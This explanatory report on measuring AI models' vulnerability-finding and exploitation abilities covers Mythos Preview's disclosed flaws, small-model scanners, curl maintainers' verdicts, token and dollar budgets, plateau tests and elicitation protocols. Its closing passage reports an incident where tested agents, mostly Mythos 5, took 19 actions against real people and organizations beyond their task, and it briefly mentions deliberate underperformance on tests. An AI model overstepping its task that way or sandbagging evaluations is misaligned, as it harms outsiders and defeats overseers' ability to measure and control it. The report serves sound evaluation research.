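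Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's leap in exploiting flaws was real, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them on a fixed budget. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of new high- and critical-severity CVEs was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages in discovery were probably fewer false reports and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

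Anthropic had published one comparison that partly addresses the point about spending. Each model got one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, between two and four times as many as Opus 4.6 (depending on whether the published counts overlap). It also took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. Extra attempts cannot explain these differences. However, the runs may have differed in cost, and the most severe results depend on skill at exploiting vulnerabilities as well as finding them.

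### Can small models find the same flaws?

AISLE disputed how exclusive these abilities were. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the code containing a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system. The flaw is an unchecked copy into a buffer, much like the user's name example. All eight models detected it. On Anthropic's harder OpenBSD flaw, one small open-weight model explained the whole problem, while another called the code robust.

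*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models had been told where to look and what kind of flaw to look for. Fort acknowledges that this makes the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve searching on their own.

The test also lacked a baseline at first. A program that answered "vulnerable" every time would have scored eight out of eight. After a reader pointed out that one model also reported a flaw in the fixed version, Fort tested seven of the models on the fixed code and published the results. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 13 of 19 runs. Only one model was right every time on both versions.

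Fort replied that the system around the model should filter out such errors, and AISLE built a scanner to test this. For each file, a model writes a short security briefing, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times. The scanner never runs the code. Given the whole 1,653-line file, six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the fixed version once. They had found the flaw more consistently when given only the relevant function, but had raised far more false alarms.

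Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's smallest models. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and Fort examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Some were real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed at least one and were investigating a memory flaw that appeared to be 26 years old. The computing for this scan and AISLE's related experiments cost under $100. Paying a person $100 per finding to check 40 of them would have cost $4,000.

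The kernel scan shows that small models can find flaws without being shown where to look. It doesn't show that they would have brought the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found to anyone's attention. Fort argues that the scanner would detect that flaw in a scan of any size, because it examines each file separately. But a reviewer would still have to pick the report of that flaw out from all the others.

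An independent rerun shows how hard it can be to separate real defects from false findings. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Google's Gemma 4 produced 30 findings that passed the review, but only one was a real defect. The model missed the target flaw because it hallucinated a length check. gpt-oss-20b detected the flaw, but the review discarded it as uncertain.

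Both failures were partly bad luck. On the file that contained the flaw, Gemma detected it in all 17 further runs, and gpt-oss-20b's finding survived the review in 11 of 14 repeats. The false alarms were more persistent. clearbluejar added a step to check whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, which cut Gemma's 30 findings to five. In five tests, clearbluejar gave this filter a correct report of the target flaw, and the filter kept it each time. The filter might work less well on unfamiliar flaws, since clearbluejar developed it with this one in mind.

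Pointing the models at the right code therefore explains part of AISLE's original result, and a scaffold with good filtering can provide some of the same help. Neither experiment tested whether small models could match Mythos Preview at exploitation. When Fort asked the small models how to overcome a size limit in the FreeBSD exploit, none proposed Mythos Preview's solution, but several suggested alternatives, which Fort did not test.

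### What curl's maintainers found

Curl was an unusually hard target. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in it over 8 to 10 months. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three described behavior already covered in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan report also listed about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

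Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing, but also wrote that AI tools in general find flaws significantly better than traditional code analysers and that the model might do better on other software. Because curl's developers had already fixed the easier problems, finding one new flaw there is weak evidence that the model was no better than the earlier tools.

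Mythos Preview had not found every vulnerability in curl either. According to AISLE, the next curl release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, six of which AISLE had reported. In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security were finding nothing more. Within days, AISLE submitted 29 reports, six of which became low-severity CVEs. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) presents this as a six-to-zero victory.

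The maintainers' decisions make this strong evidence that AISLE's system finds real flaws. However, Fort does not say which models the system used, how many runs it made or what they cost, so the results may come from a better system or from a more extensive search. Anthropic's announcement had the same weakness for most of its thousands of findings.

### What counts as a true finding?

In November 2026, curl's developers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that checks open-source software. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that they confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and the last was completely wrong. Its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw that the report described. The success rate was therefore 91% if ordinary bugs count and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. Stenberg considered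 the reports high quality but said they labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. He also noted that curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

The same distinction applies to Anthropic's published accuracy rate. Anthropic (2026) states on its disclosure dashboard that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from its models by November and confirmed 94.2% as valid. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix, so it is more comparable to curl's 91% than to curl's 11%.

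Reviewers also disagreed with the models about severity. By May, they had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and had confirmed 62.4% at that level. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

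Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also doubted the accuracy rate because Anthropic's public record listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. That inference is weaker because a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean the report was false. Anthropic withdraws an entry even when it only edits the details or learns that someone else already knew of the flaw.

The unreviewed findings are a larger source of uncertainty. The firms had examined only 17% of nearly 38,000 candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. In May, it projected that Mythos Preview's existing findings would include nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. It got that figure by applying the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings rated high or critical, so the projection is reliable only if the same rate holds for the unreviewed ones.

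In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had responded to such concerns in May, saying that maintainers were overloaded, that some had asked it to slow down, and that publishing details early would help attackers. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported, or 12%. The rest may still be real, since an overworked team can take months to fix a flaw. However, 3,225 of the reports had gone to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first.

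## How should results at different costs be compared?

The simplest way to compare two models fairly is to give both the same budget, which can be set in tokens, dollars, turns, hours or attempts. Two models given the same amount of one usually use different amounts of the others, so the choice of unit can change which model scores higher.

### What can testers keep equal?

| Kept equal | What can still differ | Models that tend to benefit |
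|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Price per token, size of a token, share of repeated text | Those that need few tokens, however expensive |
| Dollars | Prices and discounts at the time of the test | Cheap ones |
| Turns | Thinking and work within a turn | Those that do a lot in each turn |
| Wall-clock time | Speed of the provider's servers | Those on fast servers |
| Attempts | Length and cost of an attempt | Those that keep working for a long time |

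Token budgets don't depend on prices or server speed, but *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) notes that providers count tokens in different ways. Models also divide text differently, so the same source file might take 10,000 tokens in one model and 13,000 in another.

A token budget also counts all tokens equally, although their prices differ greatly. When the scaffold resends the transcript, many providers reuse their stored (cached) processing of the old part and charge much less for it. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost $0.435 per million new input tokens and $0.0036 per million cached ones. In the earlier example of a 100-turn attempt, only about 200,000 of the 10 million input tokens are new. At MiMo's prices, all 10 million cost about $4.35 without a cache and $0.12 with one.

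Equal-dollar tests favor cheap models, which is why Anthropic exempted Opus 4.1 from CyberGym's $2 limit. Prices can also change sharply. OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Costs also depend on how the tester buys access. Lee and Brumley found that requests sent directly to the providers used cached text about 99% of the time, while requests sent through an intermediary service never did. Sending requests directly halved the cost without changing the scores.

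*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that the right unit depends on the purpose of the test. Researchers who want to know whether a new training method works should avoid measuring cost in dollars, because prices change and large developers may have lower costs. Someone choosing a model for a product needs the dollar cost. So does a tester who wants to know what attackers could afford. Like Irregular, the paper recommends publishing separate input and output token counts alongside the dollar cost. MiMo's prices show that cached input needs its own count too.

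Counting turns avoids the problems of price and server speed. In ExploitBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1 took almost the same number of turns on average to reach the faulty code (144 and 141), but Gemini took nearly four hours and GLM about half an hour. Lee and Brumley also point to ExploitGym, where a two-hour limit allowed some models about eight times as many turns as others. But a turn isn't a fixed amount of work. Output tokens per turn varied about threefold between the models in ExploitBench, and a single tool call can either list a folder or run a fuzzer for an hour.

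An equal limit doesn't guarantee equal spending, because agents often stop early. DeepSeek-V4-Flash could use up to 2,000 turns in every set-up that Kang and colleagues tested on their 21-task subset. Its attempts cost $0.21 on average when they ended the first time the model stopped, and $3.36 when the scaffold prompted it to continue. In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 cost about $51 per attempt in the benchmark's own scaffold and about $10 in Codex, with a limit of 300 turns in both. It also did better in Codex, where it gained some control of the engine's memory on 20 bugs, compared with 13 in the benchmark's scaffold.

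### MiMo and GPT-5.5

Kang and colleagues report that MiMo scored 67.0% on part of ExploitBench, ahead of GPT-5.5's 58.6%. The comparison uses the 21 tasks on which Claude Mythos Preview had run its own code. The score is the share of ExploitBench's 16 achievements that a model reached in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the tasks. A model that runs its own code gets credit for all 16. Both models had three attempts per task, but most of the other conditions differed:

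| | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| Turn limit | 2,000 | 300 |
| If the model stopped early | Asked to continue or restarted from a summary | Asked to continue |
| Memory management | SCoRe, the researchers' own method | None |
| Average cost per attempt | $14.56 | $66.86 (over all 41 tasks) |

The result shows that a cheaper model can exceed a stronger one's published score. A government that treated GPT-5.5's 58.6% as the upper limit for cheaper open-weight models such as MiMo, which anyone can download, would have underestimated them.

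This comparison does not show that MiMo is the better model. MiMo had more than six times as many turns as GPT-5.5, and it used SCoRe, a context method that Kang and colleagues designed after studying why agents stall on this benchmark. With ordinary summaries instead of SCoRe, MiMo scored 53.3% in 2,000 turns, which is 5.3 points below GPT-5.5's score in 300 turns. When each attempt ended the first time MiMo stopped, it scored 32.4%. GPT-5.5 might also have gained from more turns and better summaries, but Kang and colleagues took its score from ExploitBench's published results and did not rerun it. They acknowledge that the comparison partly reflects the different budgets and set-ups.

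The 8.4-point gap is also fairly small, at about 28 of the 336 possible achievements on the 21 tasks. Running code earns all 16 achievements on a task, so moving just four tasks from 9 achievements to 16 would produce a gap that size.

Whether MiMo is cheaper than GPT-5.5 depends on which GPT-5.5 result is used. Three attempts at each of the 21 tasks cost about $920 with MiMo, while the same number of GPT-5.5 attempts would cost about $4,200 at $66.86 each. In Codex, however, GPT-5.5 cost about $10 per attempt, less than MiMo did with SCoRe. GPT-5.5 gained some control of the engine's memory on 20 bugs in Codex, compared with 22 in the more expensive set-up used for the comparison.

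### One long attempt or several short ones?

A tester with a fixed budget can spend it on one long attempt (serial spending) or divide it between several independent ones (parallel spending). McFadyen and colleagues compared the two in section 3.3.2 of their June 2026 paper. They reused up to ten of each model's existing attempts at a task and worked out which would have succeeded with fewer tokens. With a total budget of 10 million tokens, for example, they compared one attempt of 10 million with ten attempts of 1 million each, counting the task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

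| Benchmark | Total tokens | One attempt | Ten attempts | Budget above which ten did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |

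At budgets below those in the last column, the short attempts ran out of tokens before getting far. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across attempts. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each did worse with ten attempts than with one on FrontierMath, although that test had only 12 problems.

The large gains on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench probably exaggerate the benefit of dividing a budget among several attempts. Without feedback, the rule that stops a model when it keeps repeating an answer ended 98% of the attempts on Humanity's Last Exam and all of those on HealthBench. The two methods therefore had the same total budget but used different amounts of it, since a single attempt usually left much of it unused, while ten attempts together could use far more.

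Another problem with HealthBench is that a language model graded the answers unreliably. Compared with two stronger models, it scored 17% of answers more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues expected these errors to cancel out, which is reasonable for an average, but the errors can inflate a best-of-ten score because it counts only the highest-graded answer.

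This comparison did not include AISI's security tasks. FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench are closer to security work, because the agent uses tools in an environment that keeps its files between turns. Dividing the budget helped much less on these three than on the two question-and-answer benchmarks.

No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so splitting a budget of 100 million tokens into ten attempts would eliminate every success. In Project Naptime's much smaller tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro also did better with longer attempts than with more attempts. A search for unknown flaws in a large program may be different, since each short attempt can examine a different file.

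The unit matters here too, because a long attempt uses much of its token budget to reread its own transcript. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, 10 million tokens cover one attempt of 100 turns or ten attempts of about 32 turns each. The ten short attempts add up to about 320 turns, but they also produce more new text, which costs more per token than reread text. At MiMo's input prices with a cache, they would cost about two and a half times as much as the long attempt.

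### When capability curves cross

The last column of the table above marks where two capability curves cross, one for a single attempt and one for ten. The curves of two models can cross as well. Suppose model A costs $1 per million tokens and model B costs $5, and each makes one attempt per task:

| Token budget | A's score | A's cost | B's score | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | $1 | 10% | $5 |
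| 5 million | 30% | $5 | 32% | $25 |
| 25 million | 36% | $25 | 50% | $125 |
| 125 million | 39% | $125 | 62% | $625 |

Model A does better with a budget of 1 million tokens, and model B does better with 25 million. A tester who published only one of these results would mislead readers about the other budget.

At 5 million tokens, B scores 32% and A scores 30%, but B's attempt costs $25 and A's costs $5. With $25, A scores 36% and overtakes B. The curves cross just below 5 million tokens when results are compared by tokens, and somewhere between $25 and $125 when they are compared by cost. A company that wants to check every code change for $5 should choose A, while an agency worried about a well-funded attacker should pay more attention to B.

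A ranking is most reliable when one model's curve lies above the other's at every budget tested, whether in tokens or dollars. Otherwise, the tester should state the range of budgets over which each model leads. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing older and newer models at matched budgets over a wide range, because the measured rate of progress depends on the budget. Testers should repeat the test before ranking models on a small lead. If the imaginary test above had 50 tasks, for example, B's lead at 5 million tokens would be a single task.

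### Reporting score and cost together

In 2024, developers of coding agents were competing for the highest score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and their papers did not report cost as a main result. Kapoor and colleagues reran three of the most successful agents, which used elaborate methods to debug or reconsider their answers. As a baseline, they ran GPT-4 up to five times on each problem, increasing the randomness slightly each time and stopping once its program passed the problem's example tests.

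The baseline's accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Two agents cost over 50% more than the baseline, and the third cost over 50 times as much. The researchers concluded that accuracy alone cannot identify progress, because trying again can raise it. They suggested plotting each agent's accuracy against its cost. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent, or mixture of agents, is both cheaper and more accurate.

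The Holistic Agent Leaderboard applies this method to nine models on nine benchmarks, none of them in security. Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and the most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark. In a web browsing test, GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, but their scores differed by only two percentage points.

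The unit used to measure cost also affected which models were on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the researchers measured cost in tokens, but for only one when they measured it in dollars. It used tokens efficiently, but cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10.

Cost per attempt excludes the cost of developing the system. The $14.56 for a MiMo attempt, for example, leaves out the experiments that went into SCoRe. Kapoor and colleagues separate this one-time cost from the cost of each use. In one of their experiments, software searched for shorter prompts that worked equally well, which cut the cost of each question by 53% with GPT-3.5. The savings covered the cost of the search within 1,350 questions. An attacker or a security company with thousands of programs to examine can spread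 development costs in the same way, but someone with a single target cannot.

### What should a report include?

Published tests often omit the conditions a reader needs to compare results. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources describing tests on the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit and 56% did not give the number of attempts the model made at each task. Some of the tests may have had no such limit, but a reader cannot tell which ones.

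Even a model's name may not identify exactly which model was tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name, and that intermediary services may supply a compressed version by default. Few results include margins of error, partly because agents are expensive to run repeatedly. When Kapoor and colleagues reran published agents five times each in 2024, many of the original scores were higher than the best score from the five reruns.

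At a minimum, a report on a vulnerability test should state:

- Model version: the exact version, the provider, the date of the test and the reasoning-effort setting.
- Scaffold: its name and version, the prompts, and how it manages memory.
- Tools: what the agent could run, and whether it had internet access.
- Hints: any description of the flaw, fix or location that the agent received.
- Attempts: the number per task, and whether the score is pass@1, pass@k or another measure.
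- Budget: the limit on each attempt, and the tokens, turns and time that the agent actually used.
- Stopping rule: what ends an attempt, and what the scaffold does if the model stops early.
- Feedback: what the agent learned about whether its answers were correct.
- Safeguards: which ones were active, and how the score treats refusals.
- Verifier: what counts as a success, how often the check is wrong, and whether it would exist outside the test.
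- Total cost: the cost of all attempts, including failures and human checking, with the date of the prices and separate counts of new input, cached input and output tokens.
- Uncertainty: the number of tasks, the margin of error, and how many configurations the testers tried before choosing the one they reported.

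## How can testers tell how far a score is from the ceiling?

Even a fully documented test doesn't show how much more the model could have done. One success is enough to prove that a particular way of using the model works, but testers can't rule out every other way, however many failures they record. AISI points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether further engineering would let a model solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would gain. Testers can only make a large gap between the score and the ceiling less likely.

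When testers look for a better set-up and find none, a large gap between the score and the ceiling becomes less likely. How much less likely depends on how good they are at finding such gaps. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a better set-up would raise a score by at least 20 points, spends a month looking for one and finds nothing. If such a search would find a gap of that size 80% of the time, the chance that one remains falls to 17%. If it would succeed only 20% of the time, perhaps because the tester only reworded the prompt, the chance is still 44%.

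### The plateau test

A score may be near its ceiling if a larger budget no longer raises it. In their June 2026 paper, McFadyen and colleagues measure this at the end of the capability curve. If *y*(*B*) is the score with budget *B*, and *C* is the largest budget tested, the rate of improvement is

*g* = (*y*(*C*) − *y*(*C*/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

The top of the fraction is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) gives the gain from a tenfold increase at the same slope. The researchers call the remaining growth weak if *g* is below one percentage point, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. A model that scored 60% with 25 million tokens and 61.5% with 50 million would have a *g* of about 5, so it would count as still improving.

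By this rule, all ten models were still improving on AISI's CTF tasks at 50 million tokens, all six on TerminalBench at 10 million, and three of five on The Last Ones at 100 million.

A model can count as "still improving" when it is already close to its ceiling. If its slope is just above the threshold and stays the same, raising the budget from 50 million to 500 million tokens would add only about one point. The value of *g* is therefore more informative than the verdict. On TerminalBench, raising the budget from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 points, which is equivalent to about 9 points for a tenfold increase. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain of 0.3 points between 16 million and 30 million tokens is equivalent to about 1 point, which is right at the threshold. The SWE-Bench Pro verdicts followed no clear pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 counted as still improving only without feedback,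 and Opus 4.6 only with it.

Chance can easily change a verdict. On FrontierMath, each model made 60 attempts in each feedback condition, so a single late success produces a *g* of about 5.5. With no late successes in 60 attempts, the true value could still be as high as about 16. The CTF results are more precise because each model made 355 attempts, but a model with no late successes there could still have a true *g* of nearly 3. (These limits treat the attempts as independent, which makes them somewhat too narrow.)

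### Why a flat curve can mislead

A capability curve shows what a larger budget adds in one scaffold. If the scaffold stops the model from using the budget, the curve flattens below the model's ceiling.

McFadyen and colleagues used a scaffold that let a model submit more answers after its first. On average, the extra answers raised the score by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. A scaffold that accepted only one answer would have missed those gains, however many tokens it allowed. Feedback also affected the token budget at which scores levelled off. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4 stopped improving before 5 million tokens without feedback, but was still improving at 5 million when it was told whether its answers were correct.

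Testers can look for this problem by checking how attempts ended. An attempt that has stopped cannot add to the score, so the curve flattens once most attempts are over. On SWE-Bench Pro without feedback, 92% of attempts ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 8% ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, where every model was still improving, 35% ran out of tokens. The flat curves on SWE-Bench Pro are therefore weak evidence about what the models could do in a scaffold that pushed them to try something new. On ExploitBench, a message asking the model to continue made a large difference to DeepSeek and MiMo.

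A curve can also be flat for a long time before it rises. On The Last Ones, a curve of completed attacks stays at zero up to 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would calculate a *g* of zero. Counting completed steps instead of attacks reduces this problem, because the score can rise before the first attack is completed.

A flat curve is stronger evidence if it stays flat in several different scaffolds. McFadyen and colleagues used only one and acknowledge that purpose-built scaffolds could raise the scores substantially.

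### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

Searching for a better scaffold or prompt is itself an experiment, and a careless search can give the wrong answer. In July 2025, AISI introduced a checklist for such experiments. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that its researchers had been using inconsistent methods, which made it hard to apply lessons from one model or task to another. The checklist covers three areas:

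- **Experimental design:** researchers choose a suitable baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do, run a pilot study and keep information from the test tasks out of development.
- **Records:** they report results in a consistent format, including changes that did not help, so that colleagues do not repeat them.
- **Craft:** they fix obvious failures, give the model suitable tools and try the prompting techniques that might improve its performance.

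A tester can learn which changes help by making them one at a time and comparing each result with the baseline. Project Naptime's results don't show which of its individual tools helped.

Records of failed changes help a reader judge how thorough the search was. A score after two prompts and an afternoon's work may be far below the ceiling. A large gap is less likely if a team has spent months on several approaches and the last dozen changes did not raise the score. AISI also uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. A record of effort shows which kind of attacker the test resembled.

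Guidance from July 2026 is more specific about separating development tasks from test tasks. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a document from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends dividing a benchmark into three sets with no tasks in common:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
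| Exploratory | A few tasks, such as 2–5 | Trying things by hand and reading the results |
| Tuning | 70–80% of tasks | Choosing prompts, settings and other methods |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of tasks | The final reported score |

The document calls failure to separate these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose an agent solves 12 of 40 tasks (30%). The tester reads the transcripts of the 28 failures and adds advice about each one to the prompt. The agent now solves 20 tasks (50%). On 40 new tasks of the same difficulty, the original prompt again solves 12 and the new one solves 14 (35%). The tester measured a gain of 20 points on the original tasks, but the new prompt adds only 5 points on tasks it wasn't tuned on.

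Rerunning the same tasks would expose a configuration that won by luck, but not this error, because the advice would still work on the tasks that prompted it. Only new tasks can show how much of the gain carries over. The error also makes the ceiling seem closer than it is, because the tester believes the search has closed a 20-point gap. SCoRe carries some of this risk, because Kang and colleagues developed and tested it on the same benchmark. The risk is probably smaller than in the example because SCoRe contains no advice about particular bugs.

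Separate sets make the final score less precise. An evaluation set of 20–30% of AISI's 71 CTF tasks would contain only 14 to 21 tasks. A 50% score on 20 tasks has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points if the tester wants to generalize to similar tasks. The suggested percentages are a starting point, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the number of tasks usually matters more. The network's document formally excludes tests of agents but says its practices apply to many of them.

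METR (2024) recommended a similar separation but allowed some repairs during the final test. Testers could patch spurious failures, such as those caused by a fault in the test, at any stage or count those runs as successes. For real failures, testers were to make a good-faith effort to improve the model's performance on development tasks, then leave uncorrected any failures that still occurred in the final test.

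The reasons for keeping the sets separate are well established in machine learning. It is less clear how close AISI's whole checklist brings a score to the ceiling, because AISI's announcement doesn't compare results with and without the checklist.

### Forecasts from cheaper runs

A tester who can't afford a large token budget might measure the score at several smaller ones and extend the curve. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of 71 tasks, and raising the budget from 5 million to 10 million tokens adds 18 successes, a gain of about 5 percentage points. If each further doubling added the same amount, a budget of 100 million tokens would add about 17 more points. But because this forecast is based on only 18 successes, its margin of error is about 8 points either way, even if the gain per doubling stays constant.

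The slope may not stay constant. It has to fall as the score approaches 100%, and it can rise sharply if the tasks need a certain number of tokens before any success is possible, as The Last Ones does. Forecasts are more reliable when they extrapolate only a little and when some attempts have already succeeded. Forecasts of the gain from repeated attempts, such as those of Kazdan and colleagues, have been tested more than forecasts of the gain from longer attempts, but that testing did not cover finding vulnerabilities.

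Testers can also run each test on smaller or weaker models and use the trend to predict how a model trained with more computing will perform, as the forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends. This could warn a developer before it trains the larger model. However, weaker models can respond very differently to elicitation. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained so little from Naptime on the buffer overflow tests that a forecast based on its gain would have missed most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement.

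AISI calls elicitation experiments a promising way to forecast what future models can do, because an older model with better tools may show what a newer one will do without them. It describes this as an area of interest rather than an established method.

### The smallest budget that is informative

Forecasts are little use if every run with a small token budget fails for lack of tokens. Testers can avoid this by setting a minimum informative budget, the smallest budget at which a failure is useful evidence about a model's ability. Below it, strong and weak models may both score zero.

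AISI's results so far suggest that completing The Last Ones takes at least about 30 million tokens. In AISI's study with Irregular, some CTF tasks needed more than 10 million.

A tester can roughly estimate how many tokens a new task needs from the time a human expert would take. According to AISI's formula, an eight-hour task needs about 4 to 8 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If the one-hour task takes a million tokens, a test of the longer one capped at 2.5 million will probably be uninformative. But AISI fitted the formula to the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so an ordinary attempt may need considerably more.

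Nobody can measure this minimum directly for a task that no model has solved. The estimate also changes with the model. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, solved AISI's longest CTF tasks within 2.5 million tokens. A minimum based on earlier models is therefore useful for planning a test, but a model given more than that minimum may still fail for reasons other than lack of ability.

### Fine-tuning as a stronger check

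Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike adding tokens or improving prompts. It can correct habits that prompts fail to change, such as stopping early or using a tool badly, and it can reveal deliberate underperformance. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests further training on similar tasks as an optional extra step. If competent fine-tuning barely changes the score, the score is less likely to be far below the ceiling.

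Fine-tuning needs good training examples, which are scarce for tasks that models and people rarely solve. Poorly chosen examples could leave the score unchanged or lower it, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. A successful attempt may have taught the model a new skill rather than brought out one it already had. That distinction matters less when testers want to know what a well-funded team could do with an open-weight model, because the team could train the model the same way.

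For closed models, outside testers depend on the developer for access. AISI asked developers to let it fine-tune their models and turn off safeguards, according to *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It also wanted technical discussions with the staff who knew each model best, and enough time for rigorous tests. These sources explain why fine-tuning should help, but they do not report how much it raises scores on vulnerability tests.

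### Safety margins

Testers who can't rule out a gap between a model's score and its ceiling can use a safety margin, which means acting as if the model were somewhat more capable than the test showed. For example, a developer that would add safeguards if a model could solve 50% of a set of tasks might add them when the measured score reaches 30%, which protects against underestimates of up to 20 percentage points.

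Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. AISI cites research suggesting that elicitation can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A developer could therefore assume that better elicitation might give its current model the abilities of one trained with 20 times the compute. But averages and ranges from other tests may not apply to a new one. GPT-4 Turbo rose from near zero to full marks on the buffer overflow tests, which is more than any ordinary margin would have covered.

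Margins based on older models may also be too small, because newer models have tended to gain more from extra tokens. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million made the measured time horizon seven times longer. A tester limited to 2.5 million tokens could multiply their result by seven, but that may be too little for a newer model.

In 2024, METR described its testing protocol as "intended only as a conservative early warning" and wanted better evidence on elicitation. Testers still choose the size of a margin largely by judgment. They could check it by retesting older models with the best current methods and counting how often the new scores exceed the original result plus the margin.

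### What stronger tests cost

A thorough search multiplies the cost of a test. The earlier estimate of $3,550 for testing one model on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks covers a single configuration. Testing every combination of three scaffolds, four prompts and two reasoning-effort settings would take 24 configurations and cost about $85,000 for one model. A larger token cap would raise the cost further, mainly because failed attempts could run longer.

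*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports similar pressures, though none of its figures come from security tests. Running each of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's configurations eight times instead of once would raise the cost from about $40,000 to about $320,000. An independent reproduction cost $46,000. According to the article, universities, journalists and AI safety institutes are now limited by money before they are limited by technical ability.

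Researchers have cut the computing costs of question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but for agent benchmarks the best reported reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. That reduction comes from keeping only tasks solved in 30–70% of past attempts, which preserves the ranking but discards the hardest tasks. Because the hardest tasks are the most likely to reveal a new ability, this method is better for comparing models than for finding the ceiling.

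AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. The money saved can pay for testing more configurations, but a precise score from a poor scaffold may still be far below the ceiling.

### When a realistic test becomes unsafe

Safety risks, as well as cost, limit stronger tests. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing on two cyber ranges used their internet access to act against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

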